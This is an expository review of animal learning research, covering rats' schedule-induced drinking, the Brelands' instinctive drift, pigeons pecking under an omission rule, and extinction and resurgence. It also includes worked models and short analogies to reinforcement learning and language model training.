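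Rats drink too much between pellets only if they are hungry, the food comes in small portions with gaps between them, and water is within reach. The effect also appears on fixed-time schedules, so the rat doesn't need to press a lever. *Adjunctive behavior is not entirely dead, it just changed its name!*, by López-Tolsa and Pellón, gives the usual range of gaps as 10 to 120 seconds. Within that range, the gap that produces the most drinking depends on how drinking is measured. In *Combined effects of food deprivation and food frequency on schedule-induced drinking*, Castilla and Pellón fed rats every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Licks per minute changed linearly with the rate of feeding, while licks per pellet rose and then fell.

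Individual rats differ widely in how much they drink. Martín-González, Olmedo-Córdoba and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral domains in compulsive rats*, gave 48 rats a pellet every 60 seconds for an hour a day. After 20 sessions they split the rats at the median. The lower half drank an average of 4.4 milliliters in about 850 licks, and the upper half drank 15.1 milliliters in about 2,900. Any median split produces a high and a low group, but here the high group drank more than three times as much. In other experiments, some rats never start drinking excessively. Even the high drinkers in this study fell far short of Falk's figure, though their sessions were a third as long.

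How much rats drink also varies by strain. In *Effect of Schedule-Induced Behavior on Responses of Spontaneously Hypertensive and Wistar–Kyoto Rats* (Ramos, López-Tolsa and colleagues, 2019), rats waited for some of their food, and the wait grew longer over the experiment. Licking peaked at 737 licks a session in the hypertensive strain, when the wait was 27 seconds, and at 342 in the Wistar–Kyoto strain, when the wait was 33 seconds.

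Researchers have also reported schedule-induced drinking in mice, monkeys and children. Other behaviors become frequent between spaced rewards too: pigeons attack other birds, squirrel monkeys bite, pigs chew on chains, and people pace and smoke. Rats with a wheel may run, but this effect is less reliable, and the rats in Ramos and colleagues' experiment mostly ignored their wheel. Rick, Donaire and colleagues (2018), in *Can Surprising Nonreward and Adjunctive Behavior Influence Each Other?*, compared eight rats that got a pellet every minute for an hour with eight control rats that got all 60 pellets at the start. The first group ran more, but the difference was significant only after the researchers excluded one control rat that ran more than 400 meters a session.

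### Rival explanations

One early suggestion was that dry pellets leave the rat with a dry mouth. That may add to the drinking, but it can't explain why a rat would run in a wheel.

Another explanation was accidental reinforcement, as in Skinner's account of the pigeons. Falk rejected this because his rats drank straight after a pellet, when the wait for the next one was usually longest. He thought the drinking belonged to a separate class, which he called adjunctive behavior, and compared it to the way fighting birds suddenly stop to preen. He argued that an animal that badly wants to do something and can't will do something else that is easy and available. If adjunctive behavior really is a separate class, its consequences should have little influence on it. Rewarding a rat for drinking shouldn't make it drink much more, and delaying its food when it drinks shouldn't make it drink much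 less.

John Staddon classed the drinking with the interim activities of pigeons, which occur in the part of the interval when food is unlikely. On his account, rats should drink early in the interval and go to the feeder as the next pellet comes due. Rewards should hardly affect the drinking, because the rats nearly always do something else between drinking and getting food.

A third group of theories holds that rats drink to relieve an emotion, frustration. A rat that has come to expect food in the cage gets frustrated when no more food follows a pellet, and drinking relieves the frustration. If so, larger or tastier rewards should produce more drinking, because their absence is more frustrating. Previous experience of frustration should also change how much a rat drinks.

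In 2013, Peter Killeen and Ricardo Pellón returned to reinforcement. They proposed that schedule-induced drinking is ordinary rewarded behavior and that food strengthens everything the rat did before it arrived, with an effect that fades as the delay grows. A simple version of the idea is

$$s(d) = A\,e^{-kd}$$

where $s$ is how much a pellet strengthens a behavior that occurred $d$ seconds earlier, $A$ is how readily food strengthens that behavior at no delay, and $k$ is how fast the effect fades. Different behaviors have different values of $A$ and $k$, and they compete for the rat's time.

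A made-up example shows how this answers Falk's objection. Suppose food strengthens feeder visits four times as much as licking when there is no delay, but the effect on feeder visits halves with every 5 seconds of delay and the effect on licking halves with every 15. Fifteen seconds before the next pellet, the two effects are equal, because 4 halved three times is 0.5 and 1 halved once is 0.5. If food comes every 30 seconds, it therefore strengthens licking more in the first half of the interval and feeder visits more in the second. The rat drinks just after one pellet, even though the next pellet maintains the drinking.

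This resembles the discount factor of a reinforcement learning agent, except that an agent normally has one discount factor for all its actions. If feeder visits and licking faded at the same rate, feeder visits would stay four times as strong throughout the interval, and licking would never replace them.

Killeen and Pellón explain the drinking as a version of accidental reinforcement that acts over many seconds. On a fixed-time schedule, food arrives whether or not the rat drinks, so only closeness in time can strengthen the licking. If this is right, licking should increase when it brings food sooner and decrease when it delays food. Rats should also do some of their earliest drinking fairly close to the next pellet.

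### Testing the frustration theory

There is some evidence that frustration causes the drinking. Rick and colleagues cite experiments in which giving animals water, or something inedible to chew, lowered their levels of the stress hormone corticosterone during spaced feeding. Some neuroscientists still treat the drinking as a way of coping. *The development of compulsive coping behavior depends on dorsolateral striatum dopamine-dependent mechanisms*, for example, describes rats that never took up the drinking as not having adopted a coping strategy. But even if drinking calms the rats, they may not drink because they need calming.

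The results on tastier food are mixed. Rick and colleagues cite older studies in which larger or preferred rewards increased drinking, and one in which they did not. More recently, Martínez-Herrada and colleagues gave some rats their favorite pellet flavor and others their least favorite. The rats with the favorite flavor visited the feeder more, and those with the least favorite drank more. This is the opposite of what frustration should produce, but it makes sense if drinking and feeder visits compete for time.

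Rick and colleagues tested the theory more directly. They trained rats to run down an alley, with food at the end of every run for one group and half the runs for the other. If the theory was right, the second group would learn to persist in spite of frustration and would then run more in a wheel when food came once a minute. The groups did not differ overall, though they differed briefly in the middle of training. The theory also implied that rats with a history of spaced feeding would keep running for longer once food was removed from the alley, but in a second experiment they did not. With eight rats in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest effect. An older experiment had found that similar alley training made rats drink less, so frustration may play some part in drinking even if it has little to do with running.

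### Giving rats control over their food

An experimenter can test whether drinking responds to its consequences by making licks bring the food sooner. But a rat that licks a lot will then be fed more often, and how often a rat is fed itself affects how much it drinks. If its drinking increases, the cause could be the reward for licking or just the shorter gaps between pellets.

A yoked control separates these explanations. The experimenter pairs each rat with a partner in a similar cage. Whenever the first rat, the lead, gets a pellet, the partner gets one too, so both receive the same number of pellets with the same gaps between them. The partner can drink as much as it likes, and the only planned difference is that its licks have no effect on the food. If the leads drink more than their partners, the extra drinking comes from the link between licking and food. The comparison needs a fair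 number of pairs, because one naturally heavy drinker among the leads could produce the same result.

*Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior* (López-Tolsa and Pellón, 2025) describes an experiment of this kind that Álvarez, Íbias and Pellón published in 2016. A pellet came every 90 seconds, but every 10 licks took 20 seconds off the wait, so a rat that licked 30 times got its food after 30 seconds. The lead rats licked four times as much as their yoked partners. Both groups still drank early in the interval, well before the food. When licking shortened the wait only half the time, the effect was smaller. In a later phase, all the rats could shorten the wait by licking, and they all came to drink heavily.

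A second, unpublished experiment from Pellón's laboratory used a stricter delay. The lead had to lick 20 times, and the pellet came 30 seconds after the twentieth lick. By the end of 15 sessions the leads were licking about 40 times a minute and their partners about 10. The food came only about once every two minutes, which is too seldom to make most rats drink much. The experiment therefore shows that a contingency can produce heavy drinking, even across a half-minute delay, on a schedule that would hardly produce it alone. The fourfold difference doesn't show that a contingency quadruples the drinking Falk saw.

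Reberg (1980), in *Reinforcing the occurrence or nonoccurrence of interim drinking*, fed four pairs of rats every 30 seconds regardless of what they did. In one condition, one rat in each pair, the lead, earned an extra portion six seconds into the interval if it had drunk by then. The leads started drinking somewhat sooner, but their partners eventually drank about as much at about the same times. Food every 30 seconds was probably enough to make these rats drink heavily, so the extra reward added little.

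Reberg then reversed the rule, so that the extra portion came only if the lead had not drunk in the first six seconds. Two leads that were already drinking drank even more in those seconds and lost nearly all the extra portions, which made up about half of the food available in the session. Two other leads had started with this rule, before they had any drinking habit, and hardly drank. One of their partners didn't drink either, so only the other pair clearly points to an effect of the rule. After these two leads had learned to drink under the first rule, Reberg brought the second one back. They lost most of the extra food at first, then slowly cut down over many sessions, so the consequences did change their drinking even after it had become a habit.

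### When drinking delays the food

Experimenters have also tried delaying food when rats drink. In 1969, Segal and Oden fed rats every 60 seconds but delayed the food by 30 or 60 seconds when a rat licked. According to Reberg, every rat still quickly began drinking heavily, and the result became a standard argument that rewards do not control interim activities. Moran and Rudolph later tried delays from 10 seconds to four minutes, with yoked partners, and found that most partners drank much more than their leads. They also noted that Segal and Oden's leads had usually been slower to start drinking than the controls. The delays affected drinking in both experiments, but too weakly in the first to stop it.

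Later experiments used a signal to make the delay easier to notice. In *Food-Deprivation Effects on Punished Schedule-Induced Drinking in Rats*, Lamas and Pellón (1995) fed rats every 60 seconds until they were drinking steadily, then made each lick start a signaled 10-second delay. An earlier experiment with the same schedule and delay had found that rats generally drank less and that their drinking later recovered.

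Postponing food also makes it less frequent, which could itself reduce drinking. Pellón and Pérez-Padilla avoided this problem in *Punishment of schedule-induced drinking in rats by lick-dependent lever withdrawal*. Their rats pressed a lever for food on a 30-second fixed interval. A lick withdrew the lever for 10 seconds but did not stop the interval timer. The rats licked less, while their lever pressing and rate of food did not fall. The study used only three matched pairs of rats, but less frequent food can't explain the result.

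A delay gradient is a curve showing how a reward's effect on a behavior shrinks as the time between them increases. Pellón, Íbias and Killeen (2018), in *Delay Gradients for Spout-Licking and Magazine-Entering*, measured one gradient for licking and another for putting the head into the feeder. Food was due every 30 seconds, but the experimenters postponed it if the rat performed the chosen behavior during a set period just before. They varied this period from 1 to 28 seconds. A longer period meant a longer minimum delay between the behavior and the food.

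In two of the three strains tested, feeder visits fell off more steeply than licking, as Killeen and Pellón's explanation requires for drinking to dominate far from the food. In the third strain, the Wistar–Kyoto rats, both gradients were steep, and these rats drank the least. That fits the theory, since a behavior that gets little credit from distant food should be rarer, but three strains are a small sample. A rat that broke the rule also got its food later, so the curves combine the effects of delay and less frequent feeding.

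### Where the drinking falls in the interval

Rats usually drink early in the interval between pellets, but they can also come to drink heavily just before a pellet is due, which counts against the idea that they drink only when food is unlikely. In a 2011 experiment that López-Tolsa and Pellón also describe, Álvarez and colleagues fed rats every 120 seconds. One group had water only for the first 30 seconds of the interval, and the other only for the last 30. Both groups came to drink heavily, though the second drank less. When the experimenters swapped the times, the rats moved their drinking to match.

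This result rules out a strict version of Staddon's view, but it doesn't clearly support the reinforcement explanation either. If only the delay to food mattered, rats should drink more in the last 30 seconds, when food is closer. Killeen and Pellón can answer that feeder visits displace drinking then, and they may be right, but with competition included, their theory could fit either result.

The behavior of rats when expected food fails to arrive is a stronger objection to Staddon. López-Tolsa and Pellón trained rats to press a lever for food after 15 seconds and occasionally ran a 45-second trial without food. Once 15 seconds had passed, lever pressing fell by about half, but the rats licked only in occasional bursts. A behavior that fills the times when food is unlikely should have returned then, as turning briefly did in Staddon and Simmelhag's Bird 47. The rats also drank less in the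 interval after a trial without food than after an ordinary one, which suggests that drinking needs a pellet to start it.

The evidence on how the habit begins is contradictory. López-Tolsa and Pellón gave ten rats a food pellet every 30 seconds. Half received 60 pellets a day and half received 30. Early in training, the 60-pellet group first licked about 22 seconds after a pellet, only eight seconds before the next. With more training, the first lick moved to about 10 seconds after a pellet. This pattern would be expected if food first strengthens the drinking that occurs near it and feeder visits then push the drinking earlier. But *Licking Response Distributions Associated with the Acquisition of Schedule-Induced Polydipsia* (1973) describes a rat that at first drank evenly throughout a 50-second interval. Within the first session, its drinking shifted to just after the pellet, before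 it began to drink more. If the next pellet was responsible for the drinking, the rat should have started drinking more before its drinking moved away from that pellet. The 1973 result comes from one rat, and the later experiment had only five rats per group, so both are weak evidence.

### Reinforcement or induction

The 2025 review concludes that food interrupts what the rat is doing, restarts a familiar sequence of activities, and strengthens the sequence that led up to it. The order of these activities partly reflects the animal's evolutionary history, but it can change depending on what the cage and the schedule allow. Activities can support each other as well as compete. When experimenters removed the lever from rats that usually drank and then pressed, the rats temporarily drank less, although they had more time to drink. López-Tolsa and Pellón take this as a sign that drinking had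 become the first link in a chain. Much of their evidence comes from their own laboratory, and some of it is unpublished, but the yoked experiments and the punishment results make it hard to argue that drinking is a separate class of behavior that reward cannot affect.

In *Rethinking Reinforcement* (2012), William Baum disputes explanations that rely on reinforcement, a concept he calls "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect". He argues that food and other events important to an animal's survival induce a range of activities, as a stimulus does, rather than strengthening whichever activity came before. In his account, the animal divides its time among these activities, and the division changes when one of them is correlated with food over a longer period.

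The yoked experiments can't decide between the two sides, because both would predict that the lead rats drink more than their partners. When licks hasten food, each lick comes closer in time to the next pellet, which is what matters to Killeen and Pellón. But more licking also goes with more food over the whole session, which is what matters to Baum. To separate the two accounts, an experiment would have to change the delay between licks and food while keeping the overall relation between licking and food the same. Even if the results clearly favored reinforcement, induction could still explain why the rat starts drinking, since food can't strengthen drinking until it has begun.

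## Natural behavior that displaces the rewarded response

Most of the rats that drank too much lost little food, because the pellets came anyway. Commercial animal trainers ran into a more serious problem, in which natural behavior interfered with the response that earned the food. Breland and Breland (1961) described it in *The Misbehavior of Organisms*, after 14 years of training animals for zoos, store displays and television commercials. They had used operant conditioning on more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, and ten years earlier they had published an entirely optimistic report on the method.

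### Raccoons, pigs and chickens

Breland and Breland tried to train a raccoon to put coins in a piggy bank for a display. They first gave it food for picking up a coin, which it learned easily. Then they added a metal box and gave food only when the raccoon dropped the coin in. The raccoon rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When the trainers required two coins for each reward, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no food, but it got worse over time, and the trainers gave up on the display.

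Each pig had to carry large wooden coins several feet to a bank, usually four or five for one reward. The pigs did this quickly and neatly at first, but after weeks or months, pig after pig developed the same problem. A pig would still run eagerly to fetch each coin, but on the way back it would repeatedly drop the coin, push it along with its snout and toss it in the air. Breland and Breland thought the pigs might not be hungry enough, so they made them hungrier, but this rooting grew stronger. Eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins six feet, and it no longer earned enough food in a day.

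About one in five chickens trained to peck plastic capsules off the end of a slide began dragging the capsules into the cage and pounding them on the floor instead. Some did this with more than half of their capsules. The problem almost always started after the capsules began rolling down the slide. The same birds had pecked the capsules off without difficulty while the trainers were still placing them by hand.

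Other chickens earned food by pulling a loop that swung a toy baseball bat. They worked well from inside a cage, but when the trainers removed the cage to photograph them, the chickens jumped onto the field and chased the ball. They had never been able to reach the ball before, so they could not have earned food by chasing it.

Breland and Breland called this instinctive drift and summed it up as "learned behavior drifts toward instinctive behavior". The intruding movements resembled how each species handles food in the wild. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, which may help remove a crayfish's shell, and pigs root in the ground. Laziness does not easily explain the drift, because rooting a coin takes more effort than carrying it and delays the meal.

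Breland and Breland were less sure about their "dancing chicken", which only had to stand on a platform for about 15 seconds to get food. More than half the birds trained this way began to scratch at the floor, and a performing bird could make over 10,000 needless scratches in a three-hour day. They allowed that the scratching might be a superstition of the kind Skinner described. But because so many birds settled on the same movement, it looks more like the foraging behavior of the clock-fed pigeons than a habit each bird learned by accident.

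These cases are limited as evidence because the trainers picked them from a larger number of failures, reported few counts, and had no comparison animals. The cases also don't completely rule out accidental reinforcement. The raccoon eventually dropped its coin and ate, so food often followed a bout of rubbing. To rule this out, an experiment must ensure that food never follows the unwanted behavior.

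### Pecking that cancels the food

That experiment grew out of an attempt to save labor. Researchers used to teach pigeons to peck a key by rewarding movements that came closer and closer to a peck. In 1968, Brown and Jenkins instead tried lighting the key before each delivery of grain, whether or not the bird pecked. Lewon and Domjan (2026) report in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, and most made their first peck between trials 20 and 40. The procedure became known as autoshaping.

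Accidental reinforcement can't explain the first peck, since no food had yet followed one. A general increase in activity doesn't explain it either, because pecking did not reliably appear when the light followed the grain or when the two came at unrelated times. But once a bird had started, food arriving just after its pecks could have kept it pecking.

In 1969, Williams and Williams removed that possibility. They lit the key for six seconds and then gave grain, but a peck turned off the light and canceled the food for that trial. Ten birds had this rule from the start. All of them began pecking, and nine persisted. Birds that had previously earned food by pecking slowed down slightly under the new rule but went on for over 1,000 trials. The birds lost a good deal of food this way. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, note that only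 one pigeon collected more than 90% of what was available.

Food followed every trial without a peck and no trial with one, so the contingency between pecking and food (the probability of food after a peck minus the probability without one) was 0 − 1 = −1, the lowest possible value. Closeness in time doesn't explain the pecking either, since the bird was always doing something other than pecking the key just before it ate. If a later meal did strengthen a peck from an earlier trial, it should have strengthened not pecking even more, since that was more recent.

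The pigeons might have pecked to turn off the light. On trials with food, the light went off as the food came, so they might have come to find darkness rewarding. Schwartz tested this in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking* by letting pecks cancel the food without turning off the light. The pigeons still pecked on 50–66% of trials.

### How much pecking survives

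In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams gave each pigeon two kinds of trials. Pecking a red key canceled the food, while pecking a white key did not affect it, and food came equally often with both colors. The canceling rule affected the birds' pecking at the red key but did not stop it.

Williams and Williams had found that consequences could also change where the birds pecked. They lit a second key at the same time as the first, and pecks at the second key did not cancel the food. The pigeons mostly pecked this harmless key, and when the experimenters swapped the two keys without warning, the birds soon switched too. Lesaint and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than that the birds understood the rule but couldn't stop pecking. In their account, a bird that pecks the harmless key sees that key followed by food every time,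 so it becomes the more attractive of the two.

*Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen, 2006) presents a much stronger challenge. The researchers put 12 pigeons under the canceling rule for 17 to 27 sessions. Before that, some had been through about 15 sessions of ordinary autoshaping, some had been through around 200, and others had learned to peck for food. In every condition the pecking nearly disappeared, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. The researchers estimated that it would eventually settle at a rate close to that of pigeons with no reason to peck.

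Sanabria and colleagues left the key lit for a fixed period whether or not the bird pecked, while in the original experiment a peck turned it off. This can't fully explain the different results, because Schwartz also left the light on and saw plenty of pecking. It seems safest to say that pigeons will often start pecking a light that predicts food even if pecking makes them lose the food, but that many of them can learn to stop.

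An animal that stops a behavior may not have lost interest. Chang and Smith (2016), in *An omission procedure reorganizes the microstructure of sign-tracking while preserving incentive salience*, trained ten rats with a lever that slid into the cage for ten seconds before a drop of sugar water. The rats learned to approach and bite the lever. Pressing it then began to cancel the sugar for five rats. The other five were their yoked partners.

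Lever presses fell by 71% in the first group and by 22% in the second. But when Chang and Smith scored videos of everything the rats did around the lever, they found that the total had fallen by about 40% in both groups. The rats that could lose their sugar had largely replaced biting with sniffing and turning toward the lever. Bites fell from 77% to 17% of their lever-directed behavior, and sniffs rose from none to 27%. A recorder that counted only presses would have missed most of the remaining behavior. There were only five rats per group, and sniffing never lost them any sugar, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rule against sniffing would have worked as well.

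A count of a pigeon's key pecks may also combine two behaviors with different causes. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, measured how long each peck lasted. A pigeon's first pecks at a key were short whatever the procedure. Selectively rewarding short pecks did not change how often they occurred, but long pecks did respond to reward. Schwartz and Williams suggested that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding and that food directly brings out more of them.

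### A model of the conflict

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) explained the pigeons' losses as a competition between two kinds of learning. The bird learns that the light predicts food, and this prediction triggers the pigeon's innate response of approaching and pecking. It also learns what each action earns. Only the second kind of learning affects the choices of ordinary reinforcement learning agents, because their predictions of reward don't favor any particular action.

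In the model, the bird keeps three running averages of the reward $r$, which is 1 if food comes and 0 if it doesn't. The first, $v$, is the average over all trials with the light. The others, $q_{\text{hold}}$ and $q_{\text{peck}}$, are the averages for trials on which it held back and trials on which it pecked. After each trial the relevant averages move a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward the latest result, so that $v$, for example, changes by $\eta(r - v)$. The chance that the bird holds back is

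$$P(\text{hold}) = \sigma\Big(\mu\big[(1-\omega)(q_{\text{hold}} - q_{\text{peck}}) - \omega v\big]\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\mu$ sets how strongly the bracketed difference affects the choice, and $\omega$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the innate response. The term $\omega v$ is the pull toward pecking, which grows with the amount of food the light predicts, regardless of the reward for pecking.

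Under Williams and Williams's rule, holding back always earns food and pecking never does, so $q_{\text{hold}}$ approaches 1 and $q_{\text{peck}}$ approaches 0. Take $\mu = 5$. Without any innate pull ($\omega = 0$), the bird holds back with probability σ(5), or 99%. With a strong pull ($\omega = 0.8$), the formula becomes σ(1 − 4$v$). If the light predicted no food yet, the bird would hold back on 73% of trials. But holding back brings food, which raises $v$ and makes the light harder to resist. In the long run $v$ equals the share of trials on which the bird holds back, so that share must satisfy

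$$p = \sigma(1 - 4p)$$

The solution is about 0.38. The bird pecks on 62% of trials and loses the food on each of them, even though it has correctly learned that pecking produces no food. Whenever it holds back and gets food, the prediction that makes it peck grows stronger, so the conflict never ends.

A more decisive bird, with $\mu = 50$ and the same $\omega$, would do worse, holding back on only about 27% of trials. This is because a larger $\mu$ magnifies the innate pull to peck along with the learned preference for holding back. At $\omega = 2/3$, the bird loses exactly half its food whatever $\mu$ is. When pecking earns the food, the same pull helps, and Dayan and colleagues use this to explain why pigeons start pecking sooner under autoshaping than when only their pecks are rewarded.

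They also connect the model to older observations of animals and obstacles. Wolfgang Köhler found that dogs released far from a fence ran around it to reach food on the other side, while dogs released close to it ran straight at the fence. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks could not learn to run away from food even though that was the only way to get it.

The equation doesn't by itself explain why the pigs worked well for weeks before they began rooting. Dayan and colleagues hypothesize that early in training, an animal plans by considering what each action will lead to, so it can foresee what it would lose by giving in to an innate response. With practice, they suggest, habit replaces planning, and innate responses disrupt habits more easily than planning. They proposed testing this by damaging the brain areas that support habits or planning, but their paper reports no such test.

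The modeler also has to specify which action is innate, and $\omega$ can be set to produce almost any amount of pecking. Lesaint and colleagues used a related two-part model to reconcile the conflicting pigeon experiments. With a weight of 0.9 on the part that is drawn to the light, their simulated birds behaved like those of Williams and Williams, and with a weight of 0.2 they stopped pecking, as those of Sanabria and colleagues did. Lesaint and colleagues chose these weights by hand to fit the results. It is plausible that pigeons differ in this way, since rats do. It is less plausible that one laboratory happened to get nearly all of one type and the other nearly all of the opposite type, unless breeding or housing made the difference.

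### Where behavior comes from and how reward selects it

Breland and Breland blamed their failures partly on an unstated assumption that an animal comes to the laboratory as a blank slate. Staddon and Simmelhag compared reward to natural selection, since it only selects among behaviors that have other origins. They applied this comparison to both instinctive drift and autoshaping. In each, something neutral, such as a coin or a light, comes to precede food, and food-related behavior then appears in its presence, whether or not the reward procedure requires it.

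Lewon and Domjan describe an early autoshaping experiment with rats that separates the origin of a behavior from its selection by reward. A lever slid into the cage before each reward, which came whether or not the rats touched it. When the reward was food, they licked and gnawed the lever. When it was pleasant electrical stimulation of the brain, they mostly sniffed and pawed it. The schedule didn't favor gnawing over sniffing, so the difference must have come from the behavior that each kind of reward brought out in the rats.

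The distinction applies to any learner that starts with tendencies of its own, including a language model after pretraining. Such a tendency can affect later learning in two ways. First, it may be only a starting point, as in a plain reinforcement learning agent that begins by nearly always pecking. Under the canceling rule, every comparison between pecking and holding back would favor holding back, so the agent would eventually stop pecking, but this could take a long time. If it pecks on 99% of attempts and training compares attempts in groups of eight, about 92% of the groups (0.99<sup>8</sup>) contain only pecks. Every attempt in those groups earns zero, so the agent learns nothing from them.

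In the pigeon model, by contrast, the tendency keeps influencing behavior however much the bird learns about its actions. Developers often add a penalty to keep a language model near its starting point. This penalty also keeps influencing behavior, but it doesn't get stronger as the model comes to expect more reward. A closer match to the pigeon would need a predicted reward to trigger a particular behavior directly.

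These differences affect what a trainer can do about an unwanted behavior. If the tendency is only a starting point, it may be enough to make sure the learner tries the alternatives and gets rewarded for them. But Breland and Breland's baseball chickens, which already got food for hitting the ball and none for chasing it, kept chasing it until the trainers put the cage back.

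## Behavior that persists after the reward stops

Skinner's hopping pigeon made more than 10,000 hops after he stopped its food deliveries. Extinction, the decline of a learned behavior after its reward stops, can be this slow, and its speed depends on how reliably the behavior was rewarded. Even while the clock was still delivering food, most of the pigeon's hops were not followed by any.

### Why occasional rewards make habits last

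In 1945, O. Hobart Mowrer and Helen Jones trained rats to press a bar for food. Some rats got a pellet for every press, and others got one for every four presses. After the pellets stopped, the first group pressed the bar about 128 times on average, and the second about 272 times. Behavior that earned a reward only some of the time usually outlasts behavior that earned one every time, which is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

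The rats that had earned a pellet every fourth press look less persistent if we count missing pellets instead of presses. Their 272 presses amount to only 68 missing pellets, compared with 128 for the other rats. *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes a similar explanation, in which animals give up after missing some number of expected rewards. A rat that expects a pellet only every fourth press has to press more to find out that the pellets have stopped.

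Abram Amsel attributed the effect to frustration. A partially rewarded rat often gets food soon after a frustrating trial without food, so it learns to keep going when frustrated. A rat that has always found food has had no chance to learn this.

E. J. Capaldi explained the effect by memory rather than emotion. A partially rewarded rat often starts a trial remembering that the last one was unrewarded, and then gets food, so that memory becomes a cue for responding. A rat that is always rewarded has only responded while remembering food. *Avian Emotions* points out that memory of the previous trial can explain the effect when trials are seconds or minutes apart. But rats also show the effect when trials are widely spaced, which favors Amsel's explanation unless a rat can recall the previous day's outcome when it starts a run, as Capaldi thought it could.

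Behavioral momentum theory, which John Nevin developed, starts from the opposite expectation, that more reward makes behavior harder to disrupt. *Minimizing resurgence of destructive behavior using behavioral momentum theory* gives an equation that, without any alternative source of reward, reduces to

$$\frac{B_t}{B_0} = 10^{-t(c+dr)/\sqrt{r}}$$

Here $B_0$ is the response rate before extinction, $B_t$ is the rate after $t$ extinction sessions, and $r$ is the number of rewards per hour during training. The term $c$ is the disruption from breaking the link between behavior and reward, and $dr$ is the disruption from the change in the situation when the rewards disappear. With $c = 1$ and $d = 0.001$, an animal that had earned 120 rewards an hour would respond at 31% of its old rate after five sessions, and one that had earned 30 would respond at 11%. Extra rewards make the behavior less persistent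 only above $c/d$, or 1,000 rewards an hour, because their disappearance is then so obvious. Momentum theory therefore predicts the partial reinforcement effect only when the continuous rewards come very fast. The theory also defines persistence relative to the starting rate, whereas Mowrer and Jones counted presses.

The effect does not hold in several situations. When a pigeon gets frequent food with one key color and infrequent food with another, it often persists longer with the color that brought frequent food. Toads show the reverse of the rats' pattern. *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?* describes toads that crossed a runway to sit in a pool of water. Toads that could always use the pool learned faster and gave up more slowly than those that could use it only sometimes.

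Differences in the rate of reward may explain some of the positive results. *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning* found no partial reinforcement effect in mice when the rate was controlled. Another experiment had reported the effect even with matched rates, comparing a 24-second signal that always led to food with a 12-second signal that led to food half the time. But the always-rewarded mice started out responding more and never responded less than the others, so it is hard to say which group's responding declined faster.

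### Surges and returns

Behavior can increase when a reward first goes missing. In 1952 Abram Amsel and Jacqueline Roussel ran rats through two alleys in a row, each ending in a box of food. Later they left the first box empty on half the trials. The rats ran down the second alley faster after finding the first box empty than after finding food in it.

An extinction burst is a surge in a behavior at the start of extinction. In 1995 Dorothea Lerman and Brian Iwata looked for bursts in 113 sets of records from people whose treatment included extinction, and found them in 24%. They counted a burst only if the behavior exceeded its highest level from before the rewards stopped.

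Some apparent bursts have a simpler cause. If a rat presses 20 times a minute but spends 20 seconds of each minute eating, it presses at a rate of 30 a minute when it is free to press. Once the food stops, the count rises to 30 even if the rat is no keener to press. *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion* illustrates another difficulty in identifying bursts. It compared how hard people pressed a button in the last minute with rewards and the first minute without them, but three of the ten participants in the comparison groups pressed unusually hard at the start of each session, while rewards were still available.

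An extinguished behavior can also return when a newer one is no longer rewarded, which psychologists call resurgence. In a typical experiment, a rat first earns food by pressing a lever, then the lever stops working and another behavior earns the food instead. When the replacement stops earning food too, the rat goes back to the old lever. Earlier experiments had reduced resurgence by alternating between sessions that rewarded the replacement and equally long sessions that didn't. *Contingency discrimination training and resurgence* (Shahan, Hiltz and colleagues, 2025) compared unrewarded sessions of 30, 15 and 5 minutes between rewarded sessions of 30 minutes, because therapists would prefer to keep patients without rewards for less time.

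Patients often relapse in this way. *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* cites a study that found resurgence in 76% of the cases in which therapists gradually made rewards for the replacement behavior less frequent. That is about three times the rate for bursting, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules* explains that behavior counts as resurgence if it exceeds the low level reached during treatment, but counts as a burst only if it exceeds the high level from before treatment.

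### A simple value learner predicts the opposite

A simple learner keeps an estimate $V$ of how much reward a behavior brings, and after each trial moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the reward it received. When rewards stop, each trial multiplies $V$ by $1-\alpha$, so after $n$ trials

$$V_n = V_0(1-\alpha)^n$$

Suppose the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the learner stops responding when $V$ falls below 0.1. If the behavior always earned a reward of 1, $V$ starts at 1.0 and takes 22 unrewarded trials to fall below the threshold. If it earned the reward half the time, $V$ starts around 0.5 and takes 16. The partially rewarded learner stops responding sooner, like the toads and unlike the rats.

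One fix is to assume that partial reward slows later learning. A learner starting at 0.5 would keep responding past the 22 trials if its learning rate were 0.07 instead of 0.1. *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards* takes this approach, adding an arousal signal that changes the learning rate.

Another approach is to give the learner a way to notice that the rules have changed. If a behavior has always been rewarded, one unrewarded attempt is enough to reveal the change. If it has been rewarded half the time, seven unrewarded attempts in a row still have a probability of 0.5<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.8%, under the old rules, so a cautious learner might wait that long before concluding that they have changed. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a reinforcement learning agent, built by David Redish and colleagues, that used the time since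 its last reward to distinguish training from extinction. The agent showed the partial reinforcement effect.

Capaldi's idea also works for a learner that estimates value separately for each situation, if the situation includes the last outcome. The partially rewarded learner then learns that responding after a failure is rewarded half the time. The always-rewarded learner has never been in that situation, and if its estimates for new situations start at zero, it stops after one failure.

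### Why a trained model keeps its habits

These models all keep learning after the reward stops, but a released language model has fixed weights. If it tends to start solutions with "Clearly", using the word a million times without reward will not make it less likely to use that word again.

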